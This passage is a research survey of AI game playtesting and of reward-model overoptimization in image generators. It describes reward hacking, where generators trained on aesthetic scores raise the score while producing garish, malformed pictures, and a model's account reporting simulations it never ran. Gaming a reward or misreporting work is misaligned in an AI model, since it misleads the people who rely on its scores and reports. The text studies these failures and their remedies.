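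The comparison also counts only the criteria that each game passed. If a student's suggestion made a game more exciting, or the agent's made one duller, the scores would stay the same. The students therefore did better even at finding faults in how a game works, where an agent should have the best chance of matching them. The experiment didn't measure how much the students would help make the games more enjoyable.

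An agent's reports also depend on the language model behind it. GPT-5.4 mostly reported broken rules and unresponsive controls. Claude Sonnet 4.6 spread its comments more evenly and gave a similar share to pacing, difficulty and how the game felt. Nearly half of Kimi K2.5's comments were about appearance. A developer who switches models may therefore fix different things, and using several models could catch more faults.

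But a comment about pacing doesn't show that the model can tell good pacing from bad. Huang and colleagues counted the topics of the comments but did not test whether players would agree with the comments. They write that human playtesters remain irreplaceable because they feel difficulty, frustration, boredom and surprise.

### Estimating difficulty

Difficulty is easier to measure than boredom, because it affects how well people do. In *LLMs May Not Be Human-Level Players, But They Can Be Testers*, Xiao and Yang (2024) tested whether language models struggle with the same challenges as people. They used 529 Wordle puzzles, in which players guess a five-letter word and learn after each guess which letters are right. For each puzzle, they compared the number of guesses an agent needed with the human average.

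| Player | Average guesses | Correlation with human difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized Wordle solver | 3.55 | 0.08 |
| People | 3.97 | – |
| GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning and strategy tips | 5.12 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning | 6.80 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4 with only the rules | 7.79 | 0.26 |

The solver played best, but its results were the worst predictor of which words people find hard. It tracks every word that is still possible and calculates which guess will narrow the list fastest, which people can't do in their heads. GPT-4 played worse than people but tended to struggle with the same words. The comparison is a little unfair to the solver, because it had only one whole-number result per puzzle, while GPT-4's results were averages over 20 attempts. Still, the finding supports Koster's concern that a measure of a game has to take account of how people think.

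A weaker player isn't necessarily a better stand-in either. GPT-4 with only the rules was the weakest player in the table, and its results tracked human difficulty much less closely than when it was given reasoning and tips. Xiao and Yang suggest that without basic tactics, a model's play is close to random guessing.

They also tested Slay the Spire, a card game in which players build a deck and use it to fight enemies. They compared the health an agent had left after fighting each boss with how often people beat that boss. The correlation for GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning was 0.87 in the first part of the game and 0.71 in the second, compared with 0.74 and 0.48 for a program with hand-written expert tactics. Each part has only three possible bosses, which each agent fought 20 times, so the result mainly shows that the same few bosses were hard for the agent and for people. The agents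 also needed an unusually strong deck, since they won fewer than 5% of their fights with an average one.

A designer could use such results to put levels in order of difficulty, but would still have to decide how quickly the difficulty should rise. Difficulty is also not a measure of enjoyment, since a Wordle puzzle that takes most people five guesses might be the most satisfying one of the week or the most annoying.

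### Tuning a game for a simulated player

Software can also adjust a game until a simulated player gets a chosen result. *Fly, Fail, Fix* (Zook, Spjut and Tremblay, 2025) did this with Flappy Bird, with the goal of having the player pass exactly ten pipes. The researchers began with five badly tuned versions of the game. In each round, a program that had learned the game through reinforcement learning played the current version five times, and GPT-4.1 then changed settings such as the speed and spacing of the pipes.

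When GPT-4.1, the designer, received only the game's settings, the player's score stayed at zero. The score reached about ten within nine revisions, and often sooner, when GPT-4.1 also received the player's scores and flight times, pictures of the flights, or both. Even in a game this simple, GPT-4.1 couldn't work out from the settings alone how play would go.

In a version where this particular program reaches the target of ten pipes, a beginner might pass two. Zook and colleagues also found that small changes to gravity or to the strength of the bird's jump often ruined the program's play, although people could still play the game. A designer who relied on the program could discard versions that people would have enjoyed. Khajah and colleagues, who tuned Flappy Bird with human players, at least measured how long people chose to keep playing.

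*PlayCraft* (Cheng, 2026) has a target closer to fun. It aims to make games that reward practice, following Koster's theory. An agent using GPT-6.1 Sol plays a game ten times, for up to a minute each time, and writes down what it learned after every attempt. A second agent reads these reports and revises the game, aiming for a version in which a beginner gets 10% to 30% of an expert's result and an intermediate player gets 50% to 70%.

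Cheng tried this on ten games, including Snake, Pac-Man and a drone-delivery game, and measured how much new agents improved between their early and late attempts. After three revisions, agents on the highest of three intelligence settings improved by an average of 21.9 percentage points more than in the original games. The difference was 14.0 points at the medium setting and only 2.7 at the lowest. How much more the revisions gave a player to master therefore depended on the setting, and it isn't clear which setting is most like a given person.

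Cheng assumes that agents and people learn in similar ways. Even if they do, the gap between early and late attempts can grow because the early ones get worse. A game with confusing controls could score well if the agent eventually figured them out, although a person might have quit by then. The system partly guards against this by requiring the revised games to stay clear and simple.

PlayCraft also pauses the game while the agent chooses its next action. Cheng cites a test in which GPT-6 Astra passed 75% of a set of minigames when they paused between its decisions, but only 9% in real time. Testing with pauses can show whether a good strategy exists, but it gives little evidence of whether a person has time to carry it out, and in many action games that time pressure creates most of the excitement.

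### Predicting fun from the rules

A model that predicts fun directly doesn't have to play the game. Collins and colleagues, whose grid games appeared earlier, compared language models' predictions with the judgments of over 450 people on 121 two-player games. Most of the games were new, so neither the people nor the models were likely to know them. About 20 people rated how fun each game was, from 0 for the least fun game of this kind to 100 for the most fun. The researchers asked each model the same question 20 times per game and compared the averages.

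Models that answered immediately matched people's ratings poorly, and those that first wrote out their reasoning did better. But more advanced reasoning models weren't consistently closer to people's ratings than less advanced ones. People's fun ratings for one game formed two clusters, which most models failed to reproduce, though GPT-5 was one of the exceptions.

Predictions of fairness suggest one reason a stronger model might not predict people better. GPT-5's estimates of who would win were closer to the results of perfect play than those of o3, an earlier model. They accounted for 82% of the variation in those results, compared with 71% for o3's estimates and 62% for people's. But GPT-5's estimates were further from people's than o3's were. In the 3×3 game where the first player starts with two pieces, GPT-5 correctly predicted that the first player was certain to win, while many people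 missed this. If a game seems fun partly because people don't notice that one side must win, a model that predicts the certain win may rate the game too low.

The models also seemed to differ in how much weight they gave to different factors. When another model sorted the written reasoning by topic, nearly every answer about fun mentioned challenge and strategic depth, but the share that mentioned balance ranged from 48% to 86% depending on the model, and the share that mentioned the length of the game ranged from 53% to 91%.

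When judging how fun a game would be, models more often compared it with a familiar game than worked through possible moves. DeepSeek R1 made comparisons in 98.5% of its answers about fun and played out moves in only 10.8%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 97.9% and 40.9%. In one answer, about a four-in-a-row game on a 4×9 board, DeepSeek R1 assumed that pieces stack up as they do in Connect 4, although the rules didn't mention stacking. It also reported that simulations gave the first player a 75% chance of winning, but its reasoning contained no simulations. It rated the game 38 out of 100, which Collins and colleagues present as an underestimate.

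The people hadn't played the games either. They rated each one from its description, so even a model that matched their ratings perfectly would only be predicting first impressions. Those predictions are useful for estimating whether people will want to try a game. But after a few rounds of the 3×3 game, many of the raters would presumably have discovered the first player's winning trick and lowered their ratings. Without ratings from after play, we can't tell whether a model that disagreed with the raters was wrong about the fun or closer to what they would think after playing.

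### Predicting what reviewers will say

Reviews avoid much of this problem because people usually write them after playing. For *MeepleLM*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,727 board game rulebooks and 1.8 million reviews, then kept about 150,000 of the reviews. They favored reviews that link a rule to what happened during play and then to how it felt, a chain that game designers call mechanics, dynamics and aesthetics. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on these reviews. The resulting model, MeepleLM, reads a rulebook, writes out such a chain, and then produces a rating and a review.

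MeepleLM writes each review from the point of view of one of five types of player:

- System Purists care about strategy and balance, and dislike luck.
- Efficiency Essentialists lose patience with long, heavy games.
- Narrative Architects want an immersive story.
- Social Lubricators want a lively party.
- Thrill Seekers enjoy big risks and big rewards.

The types can disagree sharply. Narrative Architects gave the adventure game Talisman an average of 7.1 and called it an epic journey, while System Purists gave it 3.4 and complained about rolling dice and moving. An overall average would hide this disagreement, as it did for the grid game whose ratings fell into two clusters.

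However, the types describe individual reviews rather than the people who wrote them. Li and colleagues grouped similar reviews, reduced the groups to five types with the help of experts, and had GPT-5.1 label every review. If a review complains about luck, GPT-5.1 is likely to label it System Purist for that reason, so it isn't surprising that System Purists dislike games of luck. The labels also don't show that a reviewer would have the same taste in another game.

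### What a correlation of 0.28 means

Li and colleagues tested MeepleLM on 207 games they kept out of its training. For each game, the model produced 100 ratings and reviews, which they compared with those of real players.

| Model | Rank correlation | Pairs of games in the right order | Distance from real ratings | Real opinions it reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 0.05 | 52% | 1.01 | 11% |
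| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.25 | 62% | 0.51 | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.26 | 63% | 0.95 | 63% |
| MeepleLM | 0.28 | 64% | 0.22 | 70% |

The rank correlation, Kendall's τ, comes from looking at every possible pair of games:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

If there are no ties, MeepleLM's correlation of 0.28 means that it puts 64 of every 100 pairs in the right order and 36 in the wrong order, since 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. Guessing would get 50 right, and GPT-5.1, with a correlation of 0.26, gets about 63. With only 207 games, chance could easily produce a difference this small, so the test doesn't show that MeepleLM ranks games better than GPT-5.1.

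Suppose a designer has two game ideas and must decide which to prototype first. If the ideas are like a random pair from the test, choosing the one that MeepleLM rates higher will be right 64% of the time. Running the model costs almost nothing, so its ratings could help with this decision. A low rating would be a poor reason to abandon an idea for good, since the model is wrong more than a third of the time. The accuracy would probably be lower for two versions of the same game, because they usually differ less than two random published games.

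MeepleLM's clearest advantage is in predicting how ratings spread out. The distance in the table is how far, on average, the predicted ratings would have to move for their distribution to match the real one. For MeepleLM this is 0.22 points, less than a quarter of the distance for GPT-5.1, which tends to give most games a middling score. A designer could therefore use MeepleLM to predict whether a game is likely to divide players, and which types of player are likely to hate it.

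The test gave the models information that the designer of an unpublished game wouldn't have, though. For each game, Li and colleagues mixed the five types in the same proportions as in its real reviews, whereas a designer would have to guess who will play the game. The proportions could also reveal something about how people received the game, since many reviews in the style of an annoyed System Purist suggest that players disliked it. When the researchers removed the types from the model, its rank correlation fell to 0.13, so the types matter a lot.

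MeepleLM may also recognize some famous games from their rulebooks and draw on what it has learned about their reputations. Li and colleagues checked for this by removing the newest games from the test, and the results barely changed. But the newest games were only about a sixth of the total, so removing them could have little effect on the overall result even if the model did much worse on them. Separate results for the new games would be more informative.

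The last column of the table shows how many of the opinions in real reviews also appeared in the simulated ones. Designers could use the simulated opinions as a list of likely complaints. For example, MeepleLM's simulated System Purist review of the party game One Night Ultimate Werewolf criticized two roles that can upset the game and suggested a different rule for one of them. But the measure doesn't penalize false alarms, so a model that produced every possible complaint would score well, even though a designer couldn't act on such a list.

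Ten people compared MeepleLM's reviews with GPT-5.1's without knowing which were which. Each person looked at three games they had played and three they hadn't. They preferred MeepleLM's reviews 78.3% of the time for the games they knew and 74.2% for the others, and some said these reviews read less like marketing. This suggests that the reviews resemble what players say. The participants didn't use the reviews to improve a game, so the study doesn't show that the advice in them works.

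### Newer models mostly agree with each other

*PREFER* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, on 91 card games. The models played each game against opponents that moved at random. Five models then rated each recorded playthrough overall and separately on 12 parts of the experience, including mastery, immersion and whether the difficulty suited the player. Many of these parts come from the PXI, the player questionnaire described earlier.

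The models largely agreed about which games were good. The researchers used four models' ratings to form high, middle and low groups of games, then checked whether a fifth model ranked the groups the same way. It put 78% to 96% of pairs from neighboring groups in the same order, depending on which model was the fifth. These pairs were probably fairly easy to order, since each group covered only about ten places in a ranking of 91 games.

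Models may agree on ratings that people wouldn't share. All five models put Klondike, the game most people know as solitaire, near the bottom. Its average ratings were between 1.8 and 2.8, compared with 6.6 to 7.4 for Sixty-Six, a two-player game of tricks. Yet Klondike is one of the most widely played card games in the world. Its popularity doesn't prove that people enjoy it, and the models may have played it badly. But all five tended to give higher overall ratings to games they rated highly for mastery. They may therefore underrate a game that people play to relax, a pleasure Hunicke and colleagues call submission.

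Chai and colleagues also had their system revise the rules of games to suit each of MeepleLM's five types of player. The revised games got ratings 9.2% higher than games from the best alternative method. However, models acting as the chosen type of player both played and rated each game, so the 9.2% measures a gain in ratings from the system's own simulated players.

*Movie2Game-Bench* also needs human answers. Its AI players, which include GPT-6.1 Sol and a version of Gemini 4, explore each game for up to 400 steps before filling in the questionnaire. A model can rate the pacing 4 out of 5 without having been bored or absorbed, so its rating is useful only if it predicts the ratings of people who play the same game.

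### Which parts of playtesting still need people

Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that tests of how well AI plays are much more established than automated tests that represent real players. They argue that anyone who claims software predicts players' experience needs to compare it with people, and that checking whether the game works isn't enough. They also note that finding a fault takes different abilities from playing well, since a skilled player can miss one.

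Agents can already do much of the early checking for slow-paced browser games. They can detect that a door won't open or that a level can't be finished, and their logs record every step that led to the fault, which a person would have to reconstruct from memory. People still find more of the subtle faults, and agents are least reliable in games that depend on timing. A developer who has records of human play can check whether an agent has trouble in the same places before trusting it to judge the difficulty of new levels. For a new kind of game, people have to play first to create those records.

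Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a game that each take ten minutes to judge, and agents find that 12 are broken. Each person who would have tried all 20 saves two hours. The developer also avoids using up players' first impressions of the game on broken versions.

The other eight versions all work, but the developer has to find out which one people enjoy most. If 55% of players prefer one version to another, detecting this still takes about 780 comparisons. A model's predictions could reduce that number, but only if someone had shown that they match players' choices between versions of the same game. MeepleLM's 64% comes from comparing different published games, so the developer would first have to test its predictions on choices that real players had already made.

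## What happens when image generators chase an aesthetic score

A reward model can score a picture in a fraction of a second, so developers have trained image generators directly on scores from models such as HPSv2 and PickScore. Training often runs for hundreds or thousands of steps, and nobody looks at most of the pictures. The scores usually go up, but whether the pictures also get better depends on the scorer, how long training runs, and how developers constrain the generator.

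### Two ways to train on a score

Training most of these generators means changing how they remove noise at each step. One approach relies on the scorer being a neural network, which lets a program calculate how a slight change to each pixel of a picture would change the score. The program can then work backward through the denoising steps to calculate a gradient, which shows how to adjust the generator's parameters.

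*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) introduced DRaFT, which follows the score's gradient back through every denoising step, and a version that needs less compute because it goes back through only the last few. Xu and colleagues introduced ReFL along with ImageReward. ReFL stops partway through denoising, has the generator predict the finished picture in one step, and trains it using the gradient of that prediction's score.

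The other approach is reinforcement learning, which needs only the score itself. In DDPO, from *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), each denoising step counts as a decision, and the score arrives when the picture is finished. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) writes the direction of each update as

average of [ r(x₀, c) × Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ],

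where c is the prompt, x₀ is the finished picture, xₜ is the noisy picture with t steps to go, and r is the score. The symbol ∇ stands for the parameter changes that would make a step more likely. Every step that led to a picture thus gets a push in proportion to that picture's score.

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends this to newer generators that follow a fixed path from the starting noise to the picture. Reinforcement learning needs variation to learn from, so Flow-GRPO adds randomness to each step without changing the overall mix of pictures. As with the sorting functions earlier, training makes each picture more or less likely depending on how its score compares with the average for a group made from the same prompt, but Flow-GRPO also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are).

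Dividing by the spread means that small differences in score can affect training as much as large ones. If four pictures score 20, 21, 22 and 23, the highest-scoring one gets a push of 1.34. It gets the same push if they score 22.0, 22.1, 22.2 and 22.3. So when the pictures are nearly equal in quality and the differences in score are mostly scoring errors, training pushes as hard toward those errors as it would toward real differences in quality.

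Gradient methods are faster than reinforcement learning. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that DRaFT reached higher scores sooner. But reinforcement learning also works with scores that have no usable gradient, such as a count of objects. If the prompt asks for four apples and the picture shows three, Flow-GRPO's counting reward is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Training on rewards like this raised one generator's accuracy on GenEval, a test of object counts, colors and positions, from 63% to 95%.

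### The penalty for drifting

Both approaches can include the penalty described earlier, which subtracts τ × drift from the average score. The usual measure of drift from the original generator is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, often called the KL distance. It is the average, over pictures the tuned generator makes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each picture is under the tuned generator than under the original.

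In the earlier example, one picture in 1,000 had a garish glow that the scorer overrated. Training that raises the share of glowing pictures from 0.1% to 13% moves the generator a KL distance of about 0.5. Raising the share to 96% moves it about 6.4. If τ is 1, the second change is worth making only if it adds at least 6.4 points to the average score, but the glow adds only 5 points to each picture that has it.

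### When more training makes things worse

The standard account of how far a score can be pushed comes from work on text. Measuring true quality throughout training would have taken a huge number of human judgments, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of people. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then trained a language model on a small reward model's score and recorded the large model's score for the answers as the "true" reward.

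The true reward rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it closely followed the curve

true reward = d(a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL distance from the original model, and a and b depend on the reward model. Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.5. At d = 1, the true reward is 1. It peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7, falls to 0.98 at d = 5, and is back to zero at about 7.4, where the model is no better than before training. Beyond that point it is worse. Since d is a square root, the peak comes at a KL distance of about 7.4 and the return to zero at about 55.

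Meanwhile, the small reward model's score kept rising, so a developer who watched only that score would have had no warning. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely did better than chance.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. The curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic. GPT-4 did the judging. Neither experiment used pictures or asked people during training, so they are good evidence for the curve's general shape but don't give the values of a and b for an aesthetic score. A developer also can't work out a safe stopping point from the number of comparisons, because Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how dataset size affects the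 curve, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

### One generator, four rewards

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, examined what the decline looks like in pictures. They trained Janus-Pro, which builds a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise, for about 3,000 steps on each of four rewards:

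- HPS, the human preference score described earlier.
- Grounding DINO, a program that detects whether the requested objects are present.
- ORM, a model that judges whether the picture matches the prompt.
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

They also tracked scores that the training did not use. Training on HPS raised HPS and the LAION aesthetic score but lowered measures of whether the picture showed the right things. Scores under HPS training began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised those measures of accuracy but lowered the measures of beauty and preference. Combining the rewards gave steadier, more moderate gains. PickScore and two broader measures did not rise consistently under any of the four.

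The pictures changed in ways that fit the rewards. HPS led to vivid backgrounds and colors so saturated that the scenes looked unreal, and adding Grounding DINO didn't fix this. Grounding DINO and ORM led to plain, less varied scenes with the objects in the middle, where they are easy to detect. Malformed objects appeared under every reward, including bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

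Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures to find out why training didn't remove these faults. Both pictures in a pair came from the same prompt, but only one contained malformed objects or similar faults. The table shows how often each scorer scored the clean picture higher. Accuracy counts ties as half right, so guessing would get 50%.

| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Faulty picture higher | Accuracy |
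|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 43% and 57%, so HPS did no better than chance at this task. HPSv2 had matched 83% of people's choices on its own test set, but those choices seldom depended on a flaw like a bent racket, so a scorer could do well there without detecting such flaws. The labels in the new test record which picture has faults, though, and someone might still prefer a beautiful picture with a slightly bent racket to a dull one with no faults.

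The last row is Hong and colleagues' remedy. They took a model that can answer questions about images, asked it whether a picture contained artifacts, and used the probability of "no" as the score. Using about 200 labeled examples, a program repeatedly rewrote the question so that the score would separate clean pictures from faulty ones. They don't report a separate set of test pictures, so the 80% may be too high for new ones.

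They also had GPT-4o rate the trained generators' pictures. Training on HPS raised the smaller Janus-Pro's realism rating from 0.36 to 0.45, despite the garish colors, but lowered the larger version's from 0.55 to 0.47. If these ratings are right, training on a flawed score can improve a weak generator while making a better one worse. Gao and colleagues similarly found that larger language models gained less from this kind of training.

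### What people noticed

Human raters have confirmed that scores can rise while pictures get worse. In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the generator FLUX on HPS with several methods, including DanceGRPO, a reinforcement learning method similar to Flow-GRPO, and their own method, SRPO. Ten trained raters and three experts then judged pictures for 500 prompts on a scale from "fail" to "excellent".

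| Training | HPS score | Realism "excellent" | Overall "excellent" | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.289 | 8.2% | 5.3% | – |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 3.1% | 16 |
| DRaFT | 0.296 | 8.3% | 4.7% | 24 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.297 | 5.3% | 3.7% | 480 |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 29.4% | 5.3 |

ReFL and DanceGRPO raised the HPS score but reduced the share of pictures that people rated excellent for realism by about a third. DRaFT changed the human ratings so little that the difference could be chance. People rated SRPO's pictures far higher, although their HPS score stayed the same. Shen and colleagues wrote their own versions of ReFL and DRaFT, which may not show those methods at their best.

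Some of the damage matches the scorers' known biases. Shen and colleagues report that HPSv2 favors reddish tones, PickScore favors purple, and ImageReward favors overexposed areas. DanceGRPO's pictures often had a glossy surface and bright outlines. A measure that compares a picture's HPS score as a "realistic photo" with its score as a "CG render" also fell from 0.463 to 0.414, which indicates a drift toward the look of computer graphics.

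Which steps are trained also matters, because early denoising steps set the layout of a picture and later ones fill in color and texture. ReFL and the forms of DRaFT that use less compute train only the later steps, so they can do little about a misplaced object but can easily make everything redder or smoother. Shen and colleagues tested this by training on PickScore during the first quarter of the noise levels, the last quarter, or all of them. For each of 200 prompts, people marked which of the three pictures looked most overprocessed or lacking in detail. They marked pictures from the model trained only on the last quarter far more often than the others.

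A more accurate scorer doesn't remove the problem. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a generator for 500 steps on HPSv3, the strongest of the scorers compared earlier. When the prompt asked for a cone-shaped chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, the trained generator added a person, and the picture still got a high score. Kao and colleagues report that standard scorers often overrate pictures with people at the center, bright light or high contrast. An extra person may appeal to someone browsing, but it is a fault for a user who wanted a hat and a snowball.

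### Remedies checked by other models

The KL penalty is the most common remedy, but researchers disagree about how much it helps. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like stopping training early. At a given distance from the original model, the true reward was the same with or without the penalty. Liu and colleagues concluded the opposite with Flow-GRPO, where a generator trained with a suitable penalty kept its image quality and eventually got the same high reward as without one, although training took longer. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the systems and rewards were very different, and Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on the training settings.

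Newer experiments mostly support Liu and colleagues. In *dFlowGRPO* (2026), generators trained with and without the penalty both reached 0.93 on GenEval, but the one with the penalty did better on most other scores. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained on several rewards at once and found that a moderate penalty reduced reward hacking early in training without lowering any of the final scores. However, all three papers used automatic measures of image quality, which may have the same flaws as the rewards.

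When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a penalty, the automatic quality measures didn't fall, but the pictures became much less varied. A scorer that rates one picture at a time can't detect the loss of variety. A user who asks for four versions of a poster and gets four near-copies would notice, even if each copy scores well.

A more basic limitation is that the penalty measures how far the generator has moved, not whether the change is good. Learning to draw hands properly increases that distance just as learning to add a glow does. Gao and colleagues also note that a small but well-aimed change can alter a model's behavior a lot while adding very little distance.

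The same trouble can arise without any training. Some programs leave the generator unchanged and adjust the starting noise of a single picture to raise its score. Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, warn that this can make pictures less realistic. Their remedy resembles a KL penalty because it penalizes starting noise that has lost the statistical properties of random noise.

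Developers can also combine several scores, hoping that a picture that exploits one scorer's weaknesses will do badly on another. This works only if the scorers have different weaknesses. HPS and Grounding DINO both fail to penalize malformed objects reliably, so Hong and colleagues' generator kept producing them when the two were combined. Opposite biases can cancel out, as when a score that favors dark pictures offsets one that favors saturated colors, but Shen and colleagues argue that this compromises between the two biases without removing either. Each added scorer also has to run on every picture, and developers have to decide how much weight to give each score.

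Tests for reward hacking often rely on more reward models themselves. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) evaluates its generators with a "gold score" built from HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, though the name recalls Gao and colleagues' stand-in for people. It uses PickScore to monitor quality during training on two of its three tasks. In Hong and colleagues' test, the three scorers behind the gold score gave the clean picture a strictly higher score in only 43% to 66% of pairs. A generator could therefore produce more malformed objects while its gold score stayed the same.

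ArtifactReward targets that weakness. Adding it to HPS raised the realism rating GPT-4o gave the larger Janus-Pro from 0.47 to 0.66, compared with 0.55 before any training. The beauty rating fell from 0.65 to 0.58, probably because the colors became less vivid. The method needs few labeled examples, but it adds another large model to every scoring step and covers only one kind of fault. Only AI judges measured these gains, so we don't know how much better the pictures would look to people.

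### Remedies checked by people

SRPO, the method in the last row of the table above, scores each picture twice. It adds a wanted quality to the prompt for one score and an unwanted quality for the other, then rewards the difference:

reward = score with the wanted words − score with the unwanted words.

Suppose a plain photo scores 0.30 with "realistic" in the prompt and 0.28 with the unwanted word, a difference of 0.02. If a reddish tint adds 0.03 to both scores, the difference is still 0.02, so the generator gains nothing from the tint. SRPO also trains the early denoising steps by adding known noise to a finished picture, having the generator remove a little of it, and subtracting the rest exactly. This method alone left realism at 5.9%, so the large gain came with the relative reward.

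Subtracting the scores can cancel useful information too. If the prompt is for a dog and the picture shows a cat, both scores should fall by a similar amount, so the difference may hardly change. Developers can limit this by giving the two scores different weights. SRPO scored 0.665 on GenEval, slightly below the original generator's 0.678. The method also depends on words the scorer has learned well. It worked best for "painting", the most common style word in the scorer's training data, while "cyberpunk" left grid-like marks on the pictures and barely improved human ratings. Someone also still has to choose which quality to aim for, since "realistic" suits a photo but could spoil a cartoon.

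Kao and colleagues replace the single score with a rubric that a program learns from people's choices. Gemini 3 Flash looks at 256 pairs of pictures, explains why people might have preferred one of each pair, and turns the explanations into general rules. A smaller model then judges how likely each picture is to satisfy each rule. A statistical fit keeps up to 20 rules that best predict people's choices, and gives each one a weight. The program looks for pairs that the rules still get wrong, writes new rules for them, and repeats the process for up to ten rounds. The final score is

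w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₂₀p₂₀,

where p is the probability that the picture satisfies a rule and w is the rule's weight. The method can use far fewer than Gao and colleagues' 2,000 comparisons because the models already know a great deal about pictures, and the comparisons only have to select and weight the rules.

For each of 20 prompts, thirty graduate students picked the best of four pictures: one from the original generator and one each from generators trained with an ordinary reward model, an earlier rubric method, and the new rubric. They chose the picture from the generator trained with the new rubric 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. The paper gives a range of 40.7% to 48.9%, which is probably too narrow because the 600 choices came from only 20 prompts.

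Learning the rubric takes two to four hours on four graphics processors, but using it takes a lot of computation. Each picture needs 20 separate judgments, so a training run with 40,000 pictures needs 800,000. Kao and colleagues estimate that scoring a picture this way takes about 20 times as much computation as using a single-score model like HPSv3, and over 3,000 times as much as using a CLIP-based scorer.

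In return, developers can read the rules they are optimizing for. One rule learned from HPSv3's data puts composition and atmosphere above literal accuracy, including the number of objects, when the picture is much more attractive overall. A generator could exploit this rule by making a striking picture with the wrong number of apples. Developers can find and delete a written rule, but they can't do the same for a preference inside HPSv3, which could have this one too.

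The third remedy gives each prompt its own target. Suppose the best honest picture of a gray stone scores 6 and the best picture of a sunset scores 9. If training keeps pushing the stone's score past 6, the generator can raise it only by exploiting the scorer, perhaps by adding sunset colors. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trace much reward hacking to this problem. They blame the common practice of minimizing C − score, with the same constant C for every prompt. This formula has no point at which to stop, and changing C alone wouldn't help, because C doesn't affect the direction or strength of the push.

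Before training, Ba and colleagues generate 50 pictures for each prompt and score them with four reward models. They keep a picture unless another does at least as well on every score and better on at least one. Training then moves the generator's scores toward those of the pictures they kept. GPT-4o regularly checks for early signs of damage. If it finds any, the program drops the reward model responsible and goes back to an earlier version of the generator. In a separate test on 200 examples, GPT-4o agreed with human experts 90.5% of the time.

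The new method adds modestly to training time. Preparing the targets takes two hours, about 12% of the total training time, and each training step takes 3% longer. Ten people compared pictures for 300 prompts. They preferred the new method's pictures to the original generator's 76% of the time, and to those from a generator trained on a weighted mix of all four scores 80% of the time.

The margin was smaller, at 61%, against a generator trained only on HP, one of the two reward models left after GPT-4o's checks. HP matched 88% of people's choices in Ba and colleagues' tests, compared with 73% for HPS. Some of the improvement over the original generator probably comes from using a better scorer, and the rest from the individual targets and the other changes. The three human tests used different generators, prompts and questions, so their percentages can't be used to rank the remedies.

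## Whose taste the score contains

Flaws in the scorers cause the bent rackets and extra limbs in over-optimized pictures. But even a scorer that predicted its raters' choices perfectly could lead to pictures that many users don't want, because its scores would depend on who the raters were, what developers asked them, and how developers combined their answers.

### When the average is nobody's favorite

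Suppose a game has two equally large groups of players, who rate three designs from 0 to 10.

| Design | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Y | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |
| Z | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

Z has the highest average rating, although everyone in group 1 prefers X and everyone in group 2 prefers Y. None of the ratings is wrong, so a more accurate reward model wouldn't change the result.

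Z is a reasonable choice if all players must get the same design, because X or Y would leave half of them with a game they rate at 2. But if the developer can offer both X and Y, Z is a bad choice, because each player could pick a game they rate at 9.

Comparisons can lead to a different choice than average ratings. Group 1 ranks the designs X-Z-Y and group 2 ranks them Y-Z-X, so if the groups are the same size, every pair splits evenly and a reward model gives all three designs the same score. But if group 1 makes up 55% of the raters, X wins 55% of its comparisons with each of the others and gets the highest score. A system trained on that score would learn to produce X for everyone, including the 45% who rate it 2. Z would still have the highest average rating, at 6 compared with 5.85 for X.

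This follows from a general result proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). When raters differ in ways the data don't record, the Bradley–Terry method ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that favors whichever option beats the others most often overall. Borda count ignores how much the losing side dislikes the winner, so a small change in who rates the outputs can change what everybody gets.

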